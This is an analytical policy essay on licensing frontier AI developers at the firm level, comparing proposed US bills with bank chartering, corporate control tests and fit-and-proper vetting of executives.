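# Licensing frontier AI developers as firms: fit-and-proper tests and continuous supervision

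## What it means to license the developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators who want to regulate these companies usually propose rules for their models. Many bills define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and some would require officials to approve such models before release. Firm-level licensing applies to the company instead of to each model. A company may develop frontier AI only while it holds a license, which the government can revoke.

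Banks are already licensed this way. Before a bank opens, a regulator applies a fit-and-proper test to check that the people who own or run it are honest, competent and financially sound. After it opens, officials supervise it continuously. They may demand information at any time and use their judgment in deciding what to ask for and what to order. As of December 2026, no US federal law subjects AI developers to either the test or the supervision, though one member of Congress has proposed a federal charter for every AI company.

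### Registration, disclosure, audit, approval and license

People use "licensing" loosely for several different rules. In practice, these rules differ in what an official can refuse at the start and take away later.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the state can refuse | What the state can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File its name and other particulars with an official and keep them current | Nothing, if the filing is complete | Nothing; it can fine a developer that fails to file |
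| Disclosure duty | Publish or report set information, such as a safety plan or an incident | Nothing | Nothing; it can fine silence or falsehood |
| Audit | Let an outside assessor check its conduct against a standard | Nothing to the developer; it may turn away an assessor | The assessor's credentials, if the state grants them |
| Per-model approval | Submit each model before training, use or release | Permission for that model | Permission for that model; other models carry on |
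| Firm-level license | Show that its owners, leaders, finances and controls meet a standard, and go on meeting it | Permission to develop frontier AI at all | The same permission, and with it all the firm's frontier work |

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would regulate large developers without licensing them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a large developer would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, report serious incidents, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. A developer that breached these duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would not lose its right to train models. The Under Secretary would license the independent verification organizations, private assessors that judge how the largest developers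 manage risk, and could turn away unfit ones.

A register is in effect a licensing system if the law forbids unregistered firms to operate and lets an official remove a firm from the register for bad conduct. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body, which then requires them to follow certain practices. That system would count as licensing in the sense used here if a firm that broke the rules could lose its registration and have to stop operating, but not if it could only be fined.

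Per-model approval is also similar to a power to halt dangerous models. Approval requires the developer to make the case for a model before it is lawful, whereas a halt power leaves the model lawful until an official acts, and the official has to make the case against it. The FRONTIER Act would create a halt power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

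Governments can also stop a model with laws written for other purposes. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports Anthropic's statement that US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. It restricted the two models without a licensing system, and it could not have withdrawn Anthropic's permission to operate because no such permission exists.

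### The bank charter in outline

A group that wants to open a national bank in the United States applies to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department. The application contains a business plan, financial projections, and reports on the background and finances of the proposed directors and executives. The OCC checks these reports, and the public may comment on the application. The OCC then judges whether the organizers know banking law, whether the managers have the ability and experience the plan calls for, whether the bank will have enough capital, and whether it can expect to make a profit and run safely. The OCC can reject the application on any of these grounds.

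The OCC first gives a successful applicant preliminary approval with conditions. The organizers then raise the capital, hire the staff and build the control systems, and examiners inspect the result before the OCC lets the bank open. Some conditions still apply after the bank opens. For example, a new bank commonly has to keep its capital above a stated level and get the OCC's consent before it departs significantly from the business plan it filed.

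Examiners return every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks they work year-round. They review loans, controls and management, and tell the board what to fix. Within these limits, the bank can make each loan and start most new products without asking for approval. Licensing differs from product approval mainly in that the regulator gives up its veto over individual loans in return for access to the whole business.

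The OCC rarely revokes a bank's charter outright. It can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives. When a bank is failing, the OCC usually closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as receiver to sell the bank or wind it up. The statute also lets the OCC, after a hearing, terminate the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering.

### How the idea reached AI

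In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. He did not specify whether an "effort" meant a company or a single project. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models that year, when safety was a leading concern for many policymakers and developers. It adds that the political climate has since changed dramatically.

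Much of the early research has the same ambiguity. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for compliance, alongside a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish breaches. The paper described it as "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI." A deployment license of this sort is per-model approval, but a development license could cover either one training run or everything a company trains. The paper's abstract refers to licensing regimes for models, which suggests the narrower reading. The paper also warned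 of both overregulating and moving too slowly for the technology.

Later in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for AI legislation that advocated a licensing regime for advanced models, according to Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation. Smith identified three stages of making a frontier system at which a license could be required: assembling the computing cluster, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model in one of them and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith would begin licensing before deployment because, if the cluster has weak security, a competing country can steal the model before anyone applies to release it.

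Smith also allowed for a single license that a developer obtains before it starts and keeps by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. This is the closest of his designs to a bank charter. But the conditions he discusses are information security, model testing, and monitoring after release. None concerns the character or competence of the people who own or run the company, which a bank regulator would see as a large omission.

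Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the firm for a different purpose, which is to decide which developers a law should cover. They argue that the law should impose duties on a company based on characteristics of the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and not on whether one of its models crossed a threshold of training compute. They consider training compute a poor proxy for risk, and one likely to get worse. They also want the rules to address a developer's activities as a whole, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

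The paper takes no position on how demanding those rules should be, and says its structure could fit a range of requirements, from less to more stringent. A legislature could follow its advice fully while requiring large developers only to publish a safety plan. A supporter of licensing can use the paper's reasons for regulating the company, but the paper is not evidence that a company should need a license.

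### The law and the bills in December 2026

The Trump administration has formally disclaimed licensing. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary program for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models and states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, compared with 90 in earlier drafts, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The program may be less voluntary in practice. In October, when the administration had still not published the framework, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though the system he describes licenses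 models rather than developers.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, carry out and publish a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risk, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Trahan's office groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as closely related frontier-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act would displace much of what they require. None of the three state laws requires a company to prove its fitness before training a model.

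The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over the product. The European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But a provider needs no license to start, and the Commission does not vet its owners or executives.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*), and the elections of 3 November have changed who would write one. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and say it is still unclear what form any AI effort will take. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

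One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. The sponsors revised the text on 19 November. The strongest federal power in the July version is an emergency order that can stop a developer from training, deploying or internally using a particular model. The order expires unless the Secretary renews it.

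Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, has circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act, with a narrower power to suspend models. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to do so, CNA reported, citing Politico. Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer periodically. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists safety plans, public reports on new models and whistleblower protection among the developers' duties. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

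Other proposals also apply the government's veto to the model. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would require risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, give evaluators employee-like access inside the company, and let the government block models that fail independent tests. The embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners, but the outline, as described there, has no charter for them to enforce.

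Two proposals would require the company itself to get permission. One of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models, could lose their authorization to operate, and would need separate approval before deploying each of those models. The article lists powers to monitor development, set safety requirements and inspect models, but not to vet owners or executives, so the bill appears to license firms without testing their fitness.

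Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she announced on 1 October, comes closest to the bank model and is the only one of these proposals to make permission to operate depend on how the company is owned and run. Every AI company would have to hold a federal charter to do business in the country, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System* (2026). Particularly egregious conduct could cost a company its charter, Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports. Despite the name it is not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a legislative framework that no one has introduced, and gives the fullest list of its terms:

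- A new National AI Charter Authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger ones would need the approval of Congress. All would have to seek reapproval every ten years.
- Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to it.
- Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
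- High-risk systems would still need federal approval before release, after tests in government facilities.

The charter would therefore supplement per-model approval. The framework also differs from bank licensing. The OCC decides on a national bank's application whatever the bank's size, but Congress would vote on each large AI company, much as American state legislatures granted bank charters one at a time before the late 1830s. The published terms deal more with how a company is governed than with whether the people in charge are honest and competent. Many of the terms also serve aims other than safety. They would restrict companies' use of copyrighted work, require companies to recognize unions, and forbid them to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

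The framework also does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power and offers AI models through its cloud division, and it also develops its own Nova models. The framework does not make clear which part of Amazon would have to apply for the charter.

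## Which company in a group must hold the license

Any law that licenses AI companies must decide how to treat a company like Amazon, and Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show why this is hard. Anthropic trains the Claude models, largely on hardware that other companies own. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Amazon and Google rent data centers to Anthropic, sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and own large blocks of Anthropic's shares. Both also train their own models.

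A supervisor would have reason to oversee several of the companies involved in a frontier model. The company that trains the model decides what to build and when to release it. The owner of the data center controls its physical security, the seller of access can see who uses the model, and a large investor may be able to replace the managers. Licensing only the trainer may leave examiners with no right to enter the data center, but licensing everyone involved would require landlords and passive investors to get permission for a business they do not run.

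### Spending, revenue, compute or a single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory language defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large, varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The planned-spending test matters for licensing because it covers a rich newcomer before its first large training run.

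This wording is an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or cover any company that has trained one model using 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing. Each choice tends to select a different company in a group.

| Trigger | Company it selects | Company it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | The one that pays to develop models | A developer that spreads its costs over several companies |
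| Revenue | The one that sells to customers | A laboratory with investors' money and no product |
| Total compute | The one that uses the most computing power, or the one that owns it, depending on the wording | A tenant, if the law counts only owned hardware |
| One covered model | The one that carried out the training run | A company that buys a finished model, or combines many smaller ones |

Spending is the best basis for deciding who needs a license, because it comes before the model exists and companies already record it in their accounts. Revenue may arrive years later. California's SB 53 nevertheless defines large developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million in the previous year for a developer and its affiliates combined. Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford to write a safety plan, but it is a poor guide to whether the company is about to train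 a dangerous model.

A developer could try to escape a spending trigger by splitting $1.5 billion of research between two companies. The sample language has no clause that combines the companies' spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to look past such arrangements. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold owners liable for a company's debts, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies, labor law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

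Veil piercing probably works against shams, but it helps less with an arrangement like Anthropic's, where nobody is hiding anything and the companies have different owners and interests. Courts also usually pierce the veil after someone has suffered a loss, while a licensing office needs to know beforehand which company must apply.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and affiliates

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by training compute, revenue and spending. An entity becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its revenue or spending. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are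 revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. The bill repeats these tests on the first day of each month. A very large developer must hire an independent verification organization, which reports on it at least every six months.

AI spending here includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them. It excludes the cost of running a finished model for customers, so a company that develops and runs models in the same data center has to split the cost between the two. The revenue test counts income from any source, including advertising and rocket launches.

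Suppose a company called Lab L has a sister company under the same parent, and the parent has no revenue or AI spending of its own.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab L alone | $3 billion | $8 billion | Large |
| Sister company alone | $4 billion | $3 billion | None, if it has trained no frontier model |
| Lab L with its sister | $7 billion | $11 billion | Very large |

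L has to pass both tests to move up. If the sister had spent only $1.5 billion on AI, the total would be $9.5 billion and L would stay in the large tier. An investor that owns 27% of L but does not control it adds nothing to the total, even if it spends far more on AI than L does. The definitions have no rule for payments inside a group. If the sister spent its $3 billion on computing that it then rented to L, adding the two companies' figures could count some of that computing twice. Consolidated accounts cancel out such payments, and the bill could adopt that method.

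The sister's money raises L's tier, but the duties fall on L, and the parent and the sister have none unless they have trained a frontier model themselves. That may be enough for a law about safety plans and audits. A license needs to cover more than the developer, because a parent can cut L's security budget or dismiss its head of safety without training a model.

The definition of "affiliate" may also be too narrow. US securities rules define an affiliate as someone who "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries," controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The FRONTIER Act omits "directly." It defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary," and it also requires an intermediary when the entity is controlled by the other or shares a controller with it. Under a literal reading, a parent that owns L directly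 is not L's affiliate, but a parent that owns L through a shell company is. It is less clear whether the sister company is an affiliate. A court might treat the shared parent as the intermediary, or might decide that a parent who owns both companies directly is not one. In that case, L would stay in the large tier and would not need a verification organization.

This is probably a drafting error. There is no obvious reason to treat a distant parent more strictly than an immediate one, and the bill contains similar slips, such as references to definitions (l), (o) and (v) when its definitions are numbered. A court might well supply the missing word. But a developer that wants to avoid the top tier would have good reason to argue for the literal text, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous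 statute. Congress could close the gap by writing "directly or indirectly." It should also define "control." None of the bill's 22 definitions covers the term, so the treatment of the 27% investor depends on what a court thinks it means.

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became so cheap that a company spending $300 million could build a dangerous model, only Congress could move that company into the large tier. The text may still change. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte.

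### How bank law finds the controlling company

Bank regulators have dealt with corporate groups for decades. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, or if it controls the election of a majority of the directors. After offering a hearing, the Federal Reserve can also find that a company exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

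For many years investors had to guess what "controlling influence" meant from the Fed's past decisions and informal advice. In 2020 the Fed adopted a rule that sets out when it will presume control, leaving the investor to prove otherwise. The Fed presumes that an investor with 5% of a class of voting shares controls the bank if business between them makes up 10% or more of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses. That threshold falls to 5% for an investor with 10% of the votes, and to 2% for one with 15%. So a supplier with 12% of the votes that accounts for 6% of a bank's expenses is presumed to control it. The Fed also presumes control when an investor owns a third or more of the bank's total equity, even if few of the shares carry votes. It generally presumes that an investor with less than 5% of the votes does not control the bank.

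A company needs the Fed's approval before it takes control of a bank. It then becomes a bank holding company, and the Fed can examine it, demand reports from it and set capital requirements for the whole group. The law also keeps most holding companies out of unrelated commercial business. An AI statute that copied this rule would force Alphabet to choose between frontier AI and much of the rest of its business. A legislature would do better to borrow the control test and the right to examine the parent, and leave out the limits on other business.

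Holding companies must also support their banks. The Fed has long expected a parent to serve as a "source of strength" and put money into a bank in trouble. In the late 1980s it tried to make MCorp, a failing Texas holding company, support its subsidiary banks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the Fed lacked the power. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling the next year because the lower courts had no jurisdiction to hear the challenge, and it did not decide whether the Fed had the power. Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2010. If legislators want a rich parent to pay for its AI laboratory's security or for harm the laboratory causes, the law should state that duty from the start and specify who can enforce it.

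The control test also has an exception for industrial banks, a type that Utah charters more than any other state. A commercial company can own one without becoming a bank holding company. If an AI law exempted one corporate form in this way, developers would have a reason to adopt it.

### The main developers under these tests

**OpenAI.** A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit business with a stated public purpose). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the foundation holds 26% and Microsoft 27%, and that only the foundation appoints the board. Under the Fed's test, the foundation controls OpenAI because it chooses the directors. If Microsoft's shares carry votes, Microsoft would also control OpenAI, because its stake is above the 25% line. Microsoft probably would not control OpenAI under the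 FRONTIER Act, where control has its everyday sense.

New funding can move an investor across the 25% line. Microsoft's 27% stake dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and Microsoft bought no shares in the round, its stake fell to about 23%. Microsoft would then be below the line while still being one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. The Fed's presumptions would still cover it, because they presume that an investor with 15% of the votes has control if it accounts for 2% or more of the company's expenses. This is a good reason to copy the presumptions as well as the 25% rule.

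Founder LLC and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both count as controlling Anthropic. The company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC, and the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A licensing office would therefore need the authority to examine both bodies and to approve any change in how they share power.

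Amazon and Google would fall outside this rule. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts their stakes after the share offering at 14.7% and 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon's stake would reach 23.8% if it converted all its notes, still below a third of the equity. But Anthropic depends on its suppliers for roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count, and a supplier that can threaten to withhold computing has influence even without votes. The license itself would be a better way to deal with suppliers, since it could forbid the developer to use data centers that examiners may not enter and require notice before a major supply contract ends.

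The FRONTIER Act's registration rule would not fill this gap. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one has to name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft as long as OpenAI stays private, but Anthropic could leave out Amazon and Google once its shares trade publicly.

**Google DeepMind.** Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Brain research team in 2023. Google's parent, Alphabet, clearly controls the laboratory, but the office must still choose which company holds the license. Licensing only the laboratory would leave out the company that owns the data centers and puts the models into products, while licensing Alphabet would bring in many businesses unrelated to frontier AI. The office could license the unit that trains the models and keeps their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model),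 and impose obligations on Google and Alphabet as its controlling companies.

**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, has merged with SpaceX. If xAI is now part of SpaceX or an affiliate of it, SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites would count toward the FRONTIER Act's tiers. The merger also changes who owns a significant share. Humain, a Saudi AI company, became a significant minority shareholder in xAI by investing $3 billion, and Nairametrics reports that its holding should convert into SpaceX stock. Humain's share of the combined company will presumably be much smaller, and could fall below a disclosure threshold without Humain selling anything.

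### When the group changes or crosses a border

A license that applies only to the companies in a group on the day of application will soon be out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must renew its disclosure by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The government learns of the sale but cannot block it. Bank law requires approval before control of a bank changes, and an AI license would need the same rule for sales of the developer or its model weights.

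The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as an entity that *has trained* a frontier model or started to. If L spun out its best model into a new company that had trained nothing, the new company arguably would not be a frontier developer, though L still would be. A license should cover anyone who holds the weights of a frontier model and continues to develop it.

Some deals transfer a laboratory but no shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and paid for a license to its technology. A control test based only on shares and board seats would have missed this deal, though a spending trigger would count the new employees' work at Microsoft.

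Joint training runs can also make it unclear which company is responsible. Suppose two developers each own half of a new company that spends $12 billion training a model but has no revenue yet. If neither parent controls it alone, a court might find that it has no affiliates, which would keep it in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. The Fed's 25% test would treat both parents as controlling it. A licensing law could follow that approach and also require the joint company to hold its own license before training starts, so that one management team is responsible for security during the run.

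Foreign investment alone seldom amounts to control. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi both took part in OpenAI's November funding, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, but nothing in the report suggests that either can direct the company. The case is harder when a foreign parent trains a model abroad and sells it through an American subsidiary. Because the subsidiary has trained nothing, the FRONTIER Act places the duties on the parent, which American officials may be unable to inspect.

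The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, banking's worst case of this kind, divided its business between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, ran much of it from London, and secretly controlled an American bank through shareholders who acted as fronts. No single supervisor oversaw the whole group before regulators closed it in 1991. Congress then generally required foreign banks seeking a US branch to show that their home authorities supervise the whole group. Since 2016 the largest foreign banks have also had to place most of their US subsidiaries under one American holding company supervised by the Fed.

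An AI law could likewise require a foreign developer to sell through a licensed American company with enough money and technical staff to take responsibility for the model. That company could give examiners test access and records of use, but it could not show them how the parent trained the model or guards the weights. For that information, the licensing office would have to rely on a supervisor in the parent's country, if there is one.

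## Vetting owners, directors and executives

Once a licensing office knows who controls a frontier developer, it has to decide whether those people and their executives should run it. Britain, the euro area and the United States use fit-and-proper tests for banks, but apply them to different people and at different times.

Britain's test extends furthest down the firm's hierarchy. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016. A bank now needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or both before anyone takes a top post, such as chief executive, head of finance, head of operations or board chair. The bank itself must certify each year that more junior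 staff who could do significant harm are fit and proper. About 139,000 people held these certificates in June 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

The European Central Bank vets the board members of the euro area's largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) vets a new national bank's leaders before it opens and usually reviews any replacements for the next two years. After that, a healthy bank can generally appoint a new chief executive without asking the OCC, but a bank in trouble must give 30 days' notice. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, a buyer must also notify the regulator before taking control of a bank, and the regulator can block the purchase because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity.

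If an AI law copied the American rules, regulators might vet a developer's first executives but never their successors. The British rule suits a license better because it applies to every new holder of a post.

### The criteria and the procedure

A candidate typically files a career history, a list of other business interests, a statement of personal finances, and details of any convictions, lawsuits or regulatory penalties. The OCC (2026) told applicants in June that it would return an application unprocessed if the required reports on individuals were missing. British banks must get references from a candidate's employers over the previous six years, so that someone with a poor record cannot simply move to another bank.

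Regulators look first at honesty, including candor with the regulator. Personal finances matter because someone with heavy debts has more reason to steal or take a bribe. Regulators also want to know where owners get their money.

In its *Guide to fit and proper assessments*, revised in 2021, the ECB presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, much of it in senior management, and that other executive directors do after five. A bank can propose someone with less experience but must explain why the person is suitable. The ECB also considers whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs.

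Directors must have enough time for the job. European Union law generally limits a director of a significant bank to one executive post and two non-executive ones, or to four non-executive posts, and counts posts within one group as a single post. Candidates must also disclose conflicts of interest, such as a large shareholding in a supplier. They may have to sell the shares or stay out of certain decisions.

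The PRA interviewed about 5% of candidates, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), while the ECB normally interviews new chief executives and chairs at the top bank of a group. The regulator then approves the candidate, approves with conditions, or refuses. British regulators seldom impose conditions because doing so triggers formal notices that can stigmatize the candidate. The government plans to let banks request conditional or temporary approval themselves, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

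Sudden departures need a separate rule. British banks can fill a senior post temporarily for 12 weeks. Until April 2026 they had to get a permanent successor approved within that time, but now they only have to submit the application by then, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026). Without similar flexibility, an AI developer that lost its head of security would have to choose between stopping work and leaving the post empty.

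### Making a named person answerable

Each senior manager at a British bank has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person is in charge of. The bank also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. After a failure, the regulator can look up who was in charge.

Under the "duty of responsibility", the regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the person was a senior manager at the time, that the breach fell within the activities he or she managed, and that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it replaced that version before it took effect.

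A 2018 computer failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how this kind of accountability works for a technical post. Many customers lost access to their accounts when TSB moved them to a new system. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps. It found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB was managing its main technology supplier properly.

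A developer's head of security could likewise be responsible for protecting model weights, including in data centers that other companies own. If someone stole the weights, the licensing office would ask what the head of security had known and done about the weakness that allowed the theft. If the chief executive had refused to pay for a repair, the office would have reason to investigate the chief executive as well.

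Penalties have been rare. Between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The fine went to Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job for another three years. The PRA says the regime works mainly through everyday supervision, in which officials ask a bank to name the senior manager who will fix a particular problem.

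### The OCC's refusals of Wise and bunq

In the summer of 2026 the OCC publicly rejected applications from two foreign financial technology companies to open American banks. On 21 July it turned down Wise, a London payments company that had applied for a national trust bank in Texas. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026) found that the proposed managers and directors had shown a "persistent inability" to manage the risk of money laundering. They also lacked experience in holding and managing assets for others, which the new bank planned to do. The OCC faulted the organizers for not choosing people with the right experience.

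The OCC then refused the application from bunq, a Dutch online bank, on 4 August. The proposed chief executive planned to work part-time and spend most of the year outside the United States. The new bank's main lending product would have been unsecured credit cards, but none of the proposed leaders had experience with them, and bunq's European bank offered only secured cards. The applicants first said the initial capital would come from the majority owner's personal holdings, and later said it would come from a dividend from the Dutch bank. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026) did not accuse anyone of fraud, but it reached an unfavorable conclusion on management's "general character and fitness" because managers had given the agency inconsistent information.

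Both companies may appeal or apply again. The refusals were based on ordinary questions that an AI licensing office could also ask: whether the person has done this particular job before, whether they will be there to do it, and whether their answers stay the same from one meeting to the next. The second question could be awkward for xAI, since Elon Musk has for years run Tesla and SpaceX at once. The European limit would not allow a bank director to hold executive posts at two unrelated companies.

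### How well vetting works

Formal refusals are too rare to show how many people vetting screens out. By September 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected anyone under the regime. In the year to that month, it approved 1,146 applications for senior posts and applicants withdrew 98. American regulators usually warn weak applicants privately so that they can withdraw (Seay, 2026), which is why the Wise and bunq letters surprised the industry. Some withdrawals are therefore refusals in practice, but others happen because a candidate takes another job or a company changes its plans.

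The trend in withdrawals is equally hard to interpret. The FCA's *Theme 1* reports that withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023/24 to 389 in 2025/26 and attributes the drop to clearer guidance and better-prepared applicants, but a more lenient regulator could produce the same result.

The PRA's own evaluation was favorable. In its survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behavior in the industry. But the managers were answering their own regulator, and the PRA advised caution. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the regulated firms. The PRA also cites an independent survey of bank employees, in which the share who believed their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That survey had no comparison group, so the regime may not have caused the rise. None of this evidence shows whether vetted managers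 run safer banks.

Vetting can also fail badly. In 2010 the PRA's predecessor allowed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who had worked in a bank for a few years in his youth, to chair the Co-operative Bank. It expected experienced deputies to make up for what he lacked. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital.

The best evidence for checking a person's past comes from American financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses disciplinary and customer-complaint records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. The roughly 7% with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work elsewhere in the industry, often at firms that already employed more offenders. Mandatory references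 are meant to solve this problem.

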